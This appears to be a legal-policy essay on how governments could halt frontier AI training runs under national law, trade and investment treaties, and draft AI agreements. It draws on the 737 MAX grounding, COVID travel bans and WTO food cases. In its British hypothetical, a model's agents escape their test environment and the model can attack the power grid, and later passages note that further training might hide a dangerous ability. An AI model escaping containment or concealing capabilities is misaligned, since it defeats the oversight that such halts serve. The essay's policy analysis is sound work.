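A state could bring a nuisance claim under state law, but it would have difficulty winning a halt order before any harm had occurred, because courts usually stop a future nuisance only if it is highly probable. Evidence that a checkpoint could help design a pathogen might not meet that test while the developer kept the model secure.

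### Interim relief in England and the EU

In England, a developer could ask the High Court for judicial review of emergency regulations or a ministerial direction. A judge is available at any hour and can suspend a measure until the full hearing. To get a suspension, the developer must show a serious issue to be tried, and the judge then weighs the harm on each side. Judges are reluctant to suspend measures that protect the public unless the case against them is strong. If the evidence is secret, the court can hold a closed hearing in which a security-cleared lawyer represents the developer's interests but generally cannot discuss that evidence with the company. The court could cancel unlawful emergency regulations but not an Act of Parliament that halted the run.

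A challenge in the EU's General Court does not automatically suspend a European Commission measure. The court's president can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case, faces serious and irreparable harm, and has an interest in suspension that outweighs the interests against it. Unless it threatens the company's survival, financial loss normally does not count as irreparable, because the court might award damages later. Large developers would find this standard harder to meet than the D.C. Circuit's.

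In September 2023, Amazon persuaded the president of the EU's General Court to suspend its duty under EU platform law to publish information about its advertisements. The EU's Court of Justice restored the duty in March 2024. If a court suspended a halt order for the same six months, the training run could finish before the order was restored.

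## Treaty clauses on stricter national halts

A state can stop a training run on its own territory without a treaty authorizing it to do so. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer after a fatal collision at sea, because France could not point to a rule against it. Lawyers cite the judgment for the principle that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit, subject to its obligations under treaty and custom. The judgment also bars a state from exercising its power inside another country without consent.

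A government may close a data centre at home unless it has promised not to. No AI treaty contains such a promise, though a future one might. Many governments have already made relevant promises in trade and investment treaties.

### Minimum standards and uniform rules

A future treaty might require every party to halt a training run once the model can break into well-defended networks without human help. If one party wanted to halt earlier, when the model could do this with occasional human help, its freedom to do so would depend on whether the treaty set a minimum standard or a uniform rule.

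The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets minimum restrictions, and Article 2(11) lets parties "take more stringent measures" without asking anyone or proving a particular danger. The European Community phased out most production of CFCs, the best-known of these substances, a year before the protocol's deadline. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, a cautious party could halt a training run immediately.

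Article 4(11) of the 1989 Basel Convention, on trade in hazardous waste, lets parties impose additional requirements that better protect health or the environment, provided these are consistent with the convention and other international law. Under such a clause, the cautious party could still halt early, as long as it respected its trade and investment treaties. The Montreal wording probably also leaves those treaties binding, because it overrides only the protocol's own provisions.

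Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Member States adopt stricter protection than EU environmental laws require. They must notify the Commission but, unlike under Article 114, do not need its approval. The Court of Justice relied on this freedom in 2005 to accept German landfill rules that were stricter than the EU's. If an AI law contained such a clause, a Member State could halt a training run first and notify the Commission afterwards.

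The Council of Europe (2024) put a similar clause in its AI convention. Under Article 22, the convention does not limit a party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection". A party would hardly need this clause to halt a training run, because Article 3 already excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. The exclusion does not apply if testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must also assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" of AI, but this duty does not cover training.

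EU countries have less freedom than Article 22 suggests, because the convention requires them to apply EU rules in their dealings with one another. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces a 2025 proposal for the EU to join the convention and implement it "exclusively" through EU legislation. Germany, for example, could not use Article 22 to escape a limit in the AI Act.

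The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets a uniform rule for foreign ships passing through a state's territorial sea. The coastal state may enforce only generally accepted international standards for their design, construction, crew and equipment, because a shipowner could not rebuild a ship for every coast. Under an AI treaty with a uniform rule, a more cautious party would have to let a training run continue until the model reached the agreed level, or persuade the other parties to lower that level.

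A treaty can also reserve a decision to a common institution. Under the EU treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. If a treaty on halting AI training would change how the AI Act works, France might be unable to join it alone, even if French law already allowed the government to stop a run in France.

### Trade rules and a foreign-owned cloud operator

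Suppose a Canadian-owned company runs a data centre in another country, and its largest customer is training a frontier model there. The host government orders the operator to stop the run, although no treaty requires the government to do so.

Both countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose General Agreement on Trade in Services covers cloud computing. Each member lists the services it has opened to foreign companies. If the host has fully opened computer services, a complete ban on any of those services counts as a quota of zero. The WTO's Appellate Body applied this reasoning in 2005, when Antigua challenged American laws against online gambling.

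Stopping one run is much narrower than banning a service, because the operator can rent the same chips to someone else. Canada would have a better claim if the host had stopped this run but let a domestic operator continue a similar one. The developer has a weaker position than the operator, since it sells nothing while the model is in training. The developer's home country could reply that, under the agreement, producing a service is part of supplying it.

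The host could rely on an exception for measures that protect human life or public order. In the gambling case, the United States showed that it had a serious moral concern, but not that it applied its ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. A government would have a good defence if it halted every run with the same test results, but would probably lose if it halted only foreign-owned ones.

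The WTO's separate rules on goods would matter mainly if the host blocked deliveries of chips.

Both sets of rules also have a security exception, which lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. The United States disagrees and says each country decides for itself. If judges can check, a country could more easily use the exception to justify a halt after a model attacked another country's power grid than a halt after an accident inside a single laboratory.

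Canada could not use the WTO to restart the run in time. A panel usually takes more than a year, and the losing side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. Even a final victory would at most let Canada retaliate with trade restrictions of its own, which could make a discriminatory halt expensive for the host country.

### Investment treaties

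The Canadian operator might also bring its own claim under an investment treaty, which typically lets a foreign investor seek compensation through arbitration. These treaties cover only some pairs of countries. The United States has none in force with China or the United Kingdom, for example, so an American developer in London would have to rely mainly on British law.

Investment treaties require governments to pay for property they expropriate, including when a regulation destroys most of an investment's value without transferring ownership. A temporary halt would seldom destroy that much value, because the operator would keep its building, chips and other customers. The treaties also require "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators have interpreted as protection against arbitrary decisions, bad faith and serious procedural unfairness.

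*S.D. Myers v. Canada* shows how a temporary ban can break these promises. In November 1995 Canada banned exports of waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The ban lasted about 15 months and kept an American company from treating the waste in Ohio as it had planned. Canada cited the Basel Convention, but the arbitrators noted that the convention allowed Canada and the United States to agree on such shipments between themselves. They found that the ban was mainly meant to protect Canadian disposal companies from American competition, and awarded the American company about C$6 million. They did not treat the ban as an expropriation, because it had only delayed the company's opportunity.

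Uruguay successfully defended a tobacco rule that was stricter than a treaty required. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires health warnings on at least 30% of a cigarette packet and encourages parties to adopt stricter measures. Uruguay required 80%, and Philip Morris sued under a separate treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected all the company's claims. They accepted that Uruguay could rely on the evidence behind the tobacco convention instead of commissioning its own studies.

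A government that halts a run below an agreed level would be in a stronger position, closer to Uruguay's, if the treaty allowed stricter action, an international body had published evidence about the danger, and the same rule applied to domestic companies. Its position would be closer to Canada's in 1995 if a minister stopped a foreign-owned run a week before a domestic rival released its own model.

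Arbitrators seldom order a government to withdraw a measure, and their cases often take several years, so the run would stay stopped. But the government could owe a lot of compensation. If idle chips cost $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, a 90-day halt would cost $450 million. A small country might hesitate to risk that much on uncertain evidence.

Some investment treaties have security exceptions too, but a tribunal may find that they cover only part of a government's action. After India cancelled a contract for satellite radio spectrum, arbitrators held in 2016 that security interests justified taking back 60% of the spectrum and that India was liable for the rest. A government that stopped all of an operator's work because one training run was dangerous could face a similar result.

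### Draft agreements to halt AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. A developer planning a run of more than 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

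Inspectors from either the United States or China could refuse, so each country could be stricter than the draft requires in any party's territory. Other parties would have no such veto outside their own territory.

None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles expressly allows a party to impose stricter limits at home. Parties probably don't need that permission, because the draft requires them to prevent certain training but doesn't require them to allow any. One paragraph provides that parties and their companies "may conduct" training runs below 10²² operations without international oversight or approval. A developer could cite this paragraph to challenge a national ban on small runs, but it seems to exempt such runs only from oversight and approval under the treaty.

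A country that halted a training run would often be unable to lift the halt itself. If a government discovered an unapproved run of 10²³ operations, it would have to stop the run and report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency. Only that body could let the run resume, even if the government's own experts thought it harmless. The body could also pause an approved run that showed "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour until it judged the run safe. The United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, apparently including a decision to pause.

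National law would matter most when the United States or China vetoed an international halt. In an urgent case, the technical body's director-general could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. If a run in Japan needed 5 × 10²³ operations and had 50 days left, the lower limit would stop it for those 30 days. If China then refused to extend the change, the treaty would no longer require a halt, and Japan could keep the run stopped only under its own law. The draft treaty would neither help Japan do this nor clearly hinder it.

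The draft is much more explicit about the use of force abroad. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or even bomb another country's data centre to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the other parties would agree not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. The draft does not similarly protect a party that closes a data centre at home from trade or investment claims. This omission is odd if the aim is to encourage caution, because a domestic halt is far less dangerous than an air strike.

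An earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a worldwide moratorium above a set amount of computation. The parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). A party that wanted a lower cap might therefore wait months for one, and until then could stop a run below the existing cap only under its own law.

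Other designs would give each country a physical veto. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses proposals in which signatories hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any one can halt development by withholding its key. The most cautious signatory would then set the limit for everybody, but a hostile government could also withhold its key to hurt a competitor.

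### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have not agreed to any halt. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit on 25 September 2026 without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump had said beforehand that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

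The U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump uses the phrase for AI in general, so the White House's wording does not limit the talks to future systems.

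In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either country warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel was still in development on 12 November.

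In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before the two governments could use the channel, each would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He thinks a likely case is an AI agent that breaks into websites or other online systems in either country.

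A warning of that kind could give a government a reason to stop a run, but the government would still need the power to do so under its own law. The published terms don't require either country to halt a run or forbid it from halting one earlier or for longer than the other would.

### Caution and trade weapons

A minimum standard leaves a government free to impose a stricter halt when it sees a danger before others do. Treaty negotiators often settle for what reluctant states will accept. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the negotiating documents and found that the talks had lowered the convention's level of protection. If the same happened in talks on halting AI, a uniform rule would hold every party to the weakened standard.

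A fixed threshold also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach a given capability. At that rate, after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. The draft tries to slow this trend by restricting research, but if that failed, a cautious party would need to act before the others agreed on a new threshold.

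The main argument for a uniform rule is that governments can misuse a halt. Stopping a foreign-owned run for three months could give a domestic company time to catch up, and outsiders would struggle to judge a safety claim that rested on secret tests. Canada's PCB ban shows that governments do present protectionism as caution. International rules on health emergencies, food safety and aviation restrict early national action partly for this reason.

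A uniform rule could also reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stop at the same level, neither loses its position to a rival that continues. This benefit may fade, though. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project could reach the frozen frontier faster with each passing month. In its worked example, voluntary cooperation holds until month 18.9, after which the burden of deterring a secret advance exceeds at least one country's gain from cooperating. The month depends on assumed values, but a government that wanted to halt its own runs for longer could not count on the uniform rule surviving.

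The risk of protectionism is a good reason to require equal treatment and published explanations. It is a weaker reason to forbid early halts altogether. Compensation can make up for many unnecessary halts, but a treaty that prevented a necessary halt might allow irreparable harm.

### Two model clauses

The first clause sets a minimum:

> A party may stop a training run earlier, or for longer, than this agreement requires. It must treat domestic and foreign-owned companies alike and give the other parties its reasons within seven days. A halt that meets these conditions does not breach any trade or investment treaty between the parties.

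Suppose the run in the Canadian-owned data centre has 60 days left when tests show that a checkpoint can break into secure networks with some human help. The host government stops the run on 1 March and sends its reasons by 8 March. Only the host government can lift the halt, and it can wait until it is satisfied. If a domestic developer's model passes the same test in April and the government does nothing, the treaty no longer protects the March halt, and the data centre's operator can seek compensation.

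The clause would not cover investors from countries outside the agreement. WTO judges might also hesitate to apply it because their job is to enforce WTO rules, so the parties would be wise to repeat the promise in a WTO waiver. The clause also would not stop the developer from copying its checkpoint to another country and resuming training there.

The second clause sets a common rule with room for emergencies:

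> A party may stop a training run below the agreed level for up to 30 days. The halt then ends unless the technical body finds, by majority vote, that the run poses a serious danger. If the body makes that finding, every party must keep the run stopped until the body lifts the halt.

Under this clause, the host would again stop the run on 1 March, but the technical body would have until 30 March to test the checkpoint and vote. If it found no serious danger, the developer could resume, but would have spent $150 million on idle chips at the earlier rate. If it found a serious danger, the developer could not move the run to any other party's territory. The clause would have to ban repeated halts without new evidence, or the host could sign a new order every month.

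Under the second clause, the host would have to let the run continue if the technical body was too slow or too divided to reach a decision. Negotiators could avoid this by combining the two clauses. The host could keep the run stopped at home under the first clause, whatever the result of the vote, and the technical body would decide only whether every other country had to stop it as well.

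## National stops made before an international finding

Governments have sometimes stopped a dangerous activity before an international body ruled on it, or against that body's advice. Treaties on aviation, public health and food safety set rules for when a state may do this, and states have tested those rules in all three fields. These cases are the best available guide to how other countries might treat an early halt to AI training.

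### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX 8, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed soon after take-off the previous October, killing 189. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, and other regulators normally follow the certifying country's judgement.

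China acted first. At 9 am on 11 March, its regulator told Chinese airlines to stop commercial Boeing 737 MAX 8 flights by 6 pm, according to Business Traveller's *Chinese airlines suspend Boeing 737 Max 8 flights following Ethiopian Airlines crash* (2019). The regulator had no finding about the cause. It gave the order because two newly delivered aircraft of that model had crashed during take-off, as DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reports.

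On the same day, the FAA told foreign authorities that it had received no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. Its notice, the *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), listed 387 MAX aircraft worldwide, of which 74 were on the US register. Foreign regulators could therefore ground about four-fifths of the fleet without American agreement.

On 12 March, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2019) banned British-registered MAX aircraft from flying anywhere and foreign-registered ones from flying in British airspace, starting at 1 pm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended MAX flights from 19:00 UTC the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051-E* (2019) justified the suspension on the ground that similar causes "cannot be excluded", and described it as an interim action pending more information. EASA skipped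 its full consultation because of the urgency.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, one day after its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said it had no basis for doing so, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). By then investigators had new evidence from the wreckage, and refined satellite data showed similarities between the flight paths of the two planes that had crashed. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) still said only that the crashes might have a shared cause and that this needed investigation.

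The statute behind that order, 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), grants a kind of power that American law lacks for AI training. It lets the FAA's head issue an order that takes effect immediately once he determines that a safety emergency exists. The MAX order had no end date, and anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The law also required the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency at once.

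The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and required airlines to make specified repairs before further flight. Perez points out that the aircraft's return depended on proof that the risk was gone, not on the completion of the crash investigations. EASA made its own decision. According to FlightGlobal's *Response to Max crashes will define Boeing*, EASA's head, Patrick Ky, had promised to keep the aircraft grounded until EASA had satisfactory answers, whatever the FAA did. EASA replaced its ban on foreign operators with return-to-service rules on 27 January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

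### The duty to recognise foreign certificates

National regulators could act on the MAX without a ruling from an international body. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, sets standards but does not ground aircraft. The regulators who acted on 11 and 12 March did so before the FAA, and some of them also had to consider a treaty obligation.

Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires each party to recognise airworthiness certificates that other parties issue for aircraft on their own registers. The duty applies only if the issuing country's requirements meet the convention's minimum standards. China's order did not conflict with this article because it applied to Chinese airlines, and a state may ground aircraft on its own register. Britain, however, banned foreign aircraft, and FlightGlobal's *Why the Max grounding challenged principle of mutual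 recognition* observes that such bans appeared to contradict Article 33.

An American court, the D.C. Circuit, had already ruled against a similar ban in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond* (1981). After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, the FAA barred foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace for five weeks, and several European airlines sued. The court held that a country may close its airspace because of conditions on the ground but not because it doubts the airworthiness of particular foreign aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*.

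British officials could have justified closing their airspace to the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 in two ways. Article 9 of the convention lets a state temporarily close its airspace in an emergency or for public safety, provided it treats aircraft of all foreign nationalities alike, which Britain did. The American court's reading of Article 9 excludes this use, but that reading does not bind Britain. Officials could also have relied on the condition in Article 33 and argued that the MAX might not meet the minimum standards, though this would have been difficult because nobody yet knew what was wrong with the aircraft.

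The second answer became much stronger after investigators found the fault. In *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020), the FAA said it would use Article 33 and the convention's airworthiness standards to restrict any foreign MAX whose home regulator did not require the new design or an equally safe alternative.

Besides the airworthiness directive, EASA issued *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), which barred foreign airlines from commercial MAX flights into, within or out of the EU. These airlines already needed an EASA authorisation to fly there, so the agency was restricting a permission it had granted. This gave EASA a clear power under EU law to impose the ban, but did not settle whether the ban complied with Article 33.

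No state is known to have formally complained about the bans. The FAA grounded the aircraft two days after China did, which left the other regulators with little to argue about. The lasting damage was to trust between regulators. Nine months after the groundings, the airlines' trade body warned that the regulators' split over the MAX could add years to the certification of future models, according to Bloomberg's *Airlines Warn Max Clashes Have Fractured Plane-Approvals Process* (2019). Almond, in *After the Max*, reads the foreign groundings as a sign of doubt about the American system's impartiality.

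### The border closures of early 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) is a closer model for an international body that decides whether an agreed trigger has been met. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern on the advice of an expert committee. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day. The WHO did not recommend restricting travel or trade.

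North Korea had already shut out foreign tourists. The day after the declaration, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, and Australia announced similar rules on 1 February. The WHO repeated its advice at the end of February, though it accepted that restrictions at the start of an outbreak might give a country a few days to prepare. By 20 April every destination in the world had some travel restriction, according to the UN's tourism agency.

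The International Health Regulations (2005) bind states, but the WHO's travel advice does not. Article 43 of the regulations lets a state take measures that protect health at least as well as the WHO's recommendations. The state must base these measures on scientific principles and the available evidence or, where that evidence is insufficient, on other available information. The measures must not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection.

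If a measure significantly interferes with international traffic, the state must also notify the WHO of the measure and its health rationale within 48 hours of starting it, unless the WHO has recommended it. Refusing entry to travellers, or delaying them for more than 24 hours, generally counts as significant interference. The WHO can ask the state to reconsider the measure but cannot overrule it. The state must review the measure within three months.

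Many governments ignored even the duty to notify the WHO. Its situation report of 7 February 2020 identified 72 countries with travel restrictions, only 23 of which had officially reported them. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale during the West African Ebola epidemic. Rhymer and Speare (2017) found that about three in ten countries went beyond the WHO's travel advice or disregarded it.

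The legality of the closures themselves is less clear. In a February 2020 *Lancet* article, sixteen global health lawyers led by Roojin Habibi argued that many of them violated Article 43, because the evidence did not support travel bans and because less restrictive measures were available. A government could answer that the evidence was incomplete in February and that Article 43 allows for this. That answer is reasonable for the first weeks, but it does not excuse a failure to notify, since notification requires only a letter.

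Later research partly supports both sides. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Science* that the travel quarantine of Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, but cut cases exported to other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. They also found that international restrictions would do little unless countries reduced transmission at home, so a closure could delay the spread, but its value depended on what the government did in the meantime.

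States amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most states in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps states carry out the regulations but has no power to punish them. When the WHO makes recommendations, it must now take into account the need to keep health workers and essential supplies moving. The tests in Article 43 stayed essentially the same. The United States rejected the amendments.

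### Provisional measures on food

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health normally requires a state to base its import restrictions on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a state act provisionally on the pertinent information it has, including information from international organisations. The state must then seek the evidence it needs for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

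Japan lost two cases on these conditions. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had failed to review within a reasonable time its rules on testing imported fruit against an insect pest. Nearly four years had passed, and the missing information was fairly easy to collect. In 2003 Japan failed to defend restrictions on American apples, which it said might spread a plant disease called fire blight. Scientists had studied the disease for about two centuries, so there was enough evidence to assess the risk. The Appellate Body explained that evidence is "insufficient" when there is too little for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this condition.

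A 2008 Appellate Body ruling helps states that want more protection than an international body considers necessary. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, although the body that sets international food standards had judged several of the hormones safe. The Appellate Body held that evidence sufficient for the international assessment was not necessarily sufficient for a state that had chosen a higher level of protection. But it could not complete its analysis, so it did not decide whether the ban was lawful.

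### What a state owes after acting first

| Agreement | When a state may act first | What it must do next | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 33 | Against its own aircraft under its own law; against foreign aircraft if their certificates rest on requirements below the minimum | Recognise foreign certificates that meet the minimum | Other states can complain; airlines may sue in national courts |
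| International Health Regulations, Article 43 | When the available evidence or information supports the measure and no milder one would do | Notify the WHO within 48 hours and review within three months | The WHO can ask it to reconsider |
| WTO food-safety agreement, Article 5.7 | When there is too little evidence for a risk assessment | Seek more evidence and review within a reasonable time | Other members can bring a case and eventually retaliate |

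The health and food rules let a government act on weak evidence at first, but it should then strengthen its justification. A state can breach these rules by failing to notify anyone or look for better evidence, even if the danger was real, but not merely because the danger turns out to be small. Article 33 is stricter because it doesn't expressly allow a state any period in which to doubt a foreign certificate.

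None of these agreements gives regulators the power to act domestically. The British, European and American regulators each cited their own legislation when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

The duties that follow an early stop are simple to draft, but the health record shows that states can easily ignore them. The WTO's rules have more force because a state that loses a dispute may eventually face retaliation. An AI treaty that protected states from trade and investment claims only if they gave timely notice, as the first model clause does, would give them a more immediate reason to comply.

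### A halt on day 2 and a report on day 30

Suppose a developer is training a model in a British data centre, and the run has 60 days left. The government's AI Security Institute tests a checkpoint and reports that the model can break into the electricity grid's control systems without human help. The model's agents have also escaped their test environment once. Britain belongs to an imaginary AI treaty that copies the 48-hour notice in Article 43 and the duties in Article 5.7. If an international technical body decides that a model has reached the treaty's trigger, every party must stop training comparable models.

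| Day | Event | British law | The treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The institute reports | It has no power to stop the run | No halt is required yet |
| 2 | Ministers halt the run | They make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act and lay them before Parliament | An early halt is allowed on the available evidence |
| 4 | Britain sends its reasons | No separate step | The 48-hour deadline for notice |
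| 8 | Parliament votes | The regulations lapse at the end of the day unless both Houses have approved them | Britain must keep seeking evidence |
| 30 | The technical body reports | The report does not change the regulations | Britain must review the halt |
| 31 | The regulations reach their limit | They lapse at the end of the day | The treaty does not extend them |

Ministers could act by day 2 only if they had already prepared a draft, although the US government's letter to Anthropic shows that a government can bind a developer about that fast. Without the escape, ministers would struggle to show that an emergency was about to occur.

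If the technical body agrees with Britain, the treaty makes Britain's voluntary halt mandatory and requires the other parties to stop comparable runs. But a treaty does not change British law until Parliament legislates. Ministers would need new emergency regulations by the end of day 31, and would have to show again that the need was urgent. The body's report would help them, but a dangerous capability is not by itself an emergency under the Act. Unless ministers or Parliament acted in time, the developer could lawfully resume training while Britain was in breach of the treaty. A government that joined such a treaty would be wise to pass a law making the body's finding legal grounds for a domestic halt.

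Suppose instead that the body disagrees because its testers could not reproduce the attack on the grid. Britain would have to review the halt but, on the reasoning of the hormones ruling, would not automatically have to lift it. It could argue that it accepts less risk than the treaty's minimum standard allows, and explain why its own tests remain credible. Defending the halt in the High Court would be harder. The developer would cite the report as evidence that the halt was no longer necessary or proportionate, and ministers would have to meet both requirements to make new regulations. They would probably let the existing regulations lapse, perhaps after the developer had agreed to repair its test environment.

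The hardest case is a body that cannot decide, as happened at the first meeting of the WHO's committee in 2020. If the testers need three more weeks because their results conflict, the evidence may well be insufficient in the sense of Article 5.7. Britain could then keep the halt as a provisional measure while it helped with the tests. Article 5.7's reasoning would not support the halt if the experts had enough evidence but their governments voted along political lines. The treaty should therefore say whether a national halt may continue after a deadlock. British law would still require new regulations or an Act before day 32.

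The provisional order proposed in the FRONTIER Act would fit this timetable better than British law does, because it would last 45 days, until about two weeks after the international report.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

A grounded aircraft doesn't change, and engineers can take it apart. The FAA identified an unsafe condition in the MAX, approved a changed design and specified the repairs. Engineers can also test a stopped model's checkpoint, but failing to make it misbehave doesn't prove that it can't. They may also have no comparable way to repair the model. Further training might remove a dangerous ability or merely hide it, and a halt order would normally forbid that training without an exception. The FAA made exceptions to its ban, allowing flights without passengers for repairs and testing. A halt order would need a similar exception for supervised safety work.

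The groundings also protected people in the countries that ordered them. Once China stopped its MAX flights, passengers on Chinese airlines were safe from the fault, whatever the FAA did. A British halt would protect Britain from the stopped run, but not from an American or Chinese model with the same ability to attack the grid. In this respect a halt is more like a border closure during an epidemic, which gives a country time to prepare but does not remove the danger abroad.

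Rivals may also continue training during a national halt, and one might reach the same capability a month later with weaker security. When the MAX was grounded, airlines with other aircraft gained business but came no closer to building something dangerous. A halted AI company would repeatedly raise the risk from rivals, and its government might share the concern. The pressure to lift the halt would be strongest while the technical body was still collecting evidence.

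Other countries grounded the MAX within days of China partly because they could see the same crashes and had MAX aircraft on their registers. The FAA's notice listed 59 operators worldwide. Evidence from a training run usually stays inside the company and perhaps one government, and far fewer countries host frontier training. Britain could share its test results with the technical body, but a full account of how a model broke into the grid would help an attacker. Without such evidence, the American and Chinese governments would have to take a British warning largely on trust, and they could let their own developers continue training until the body reported.
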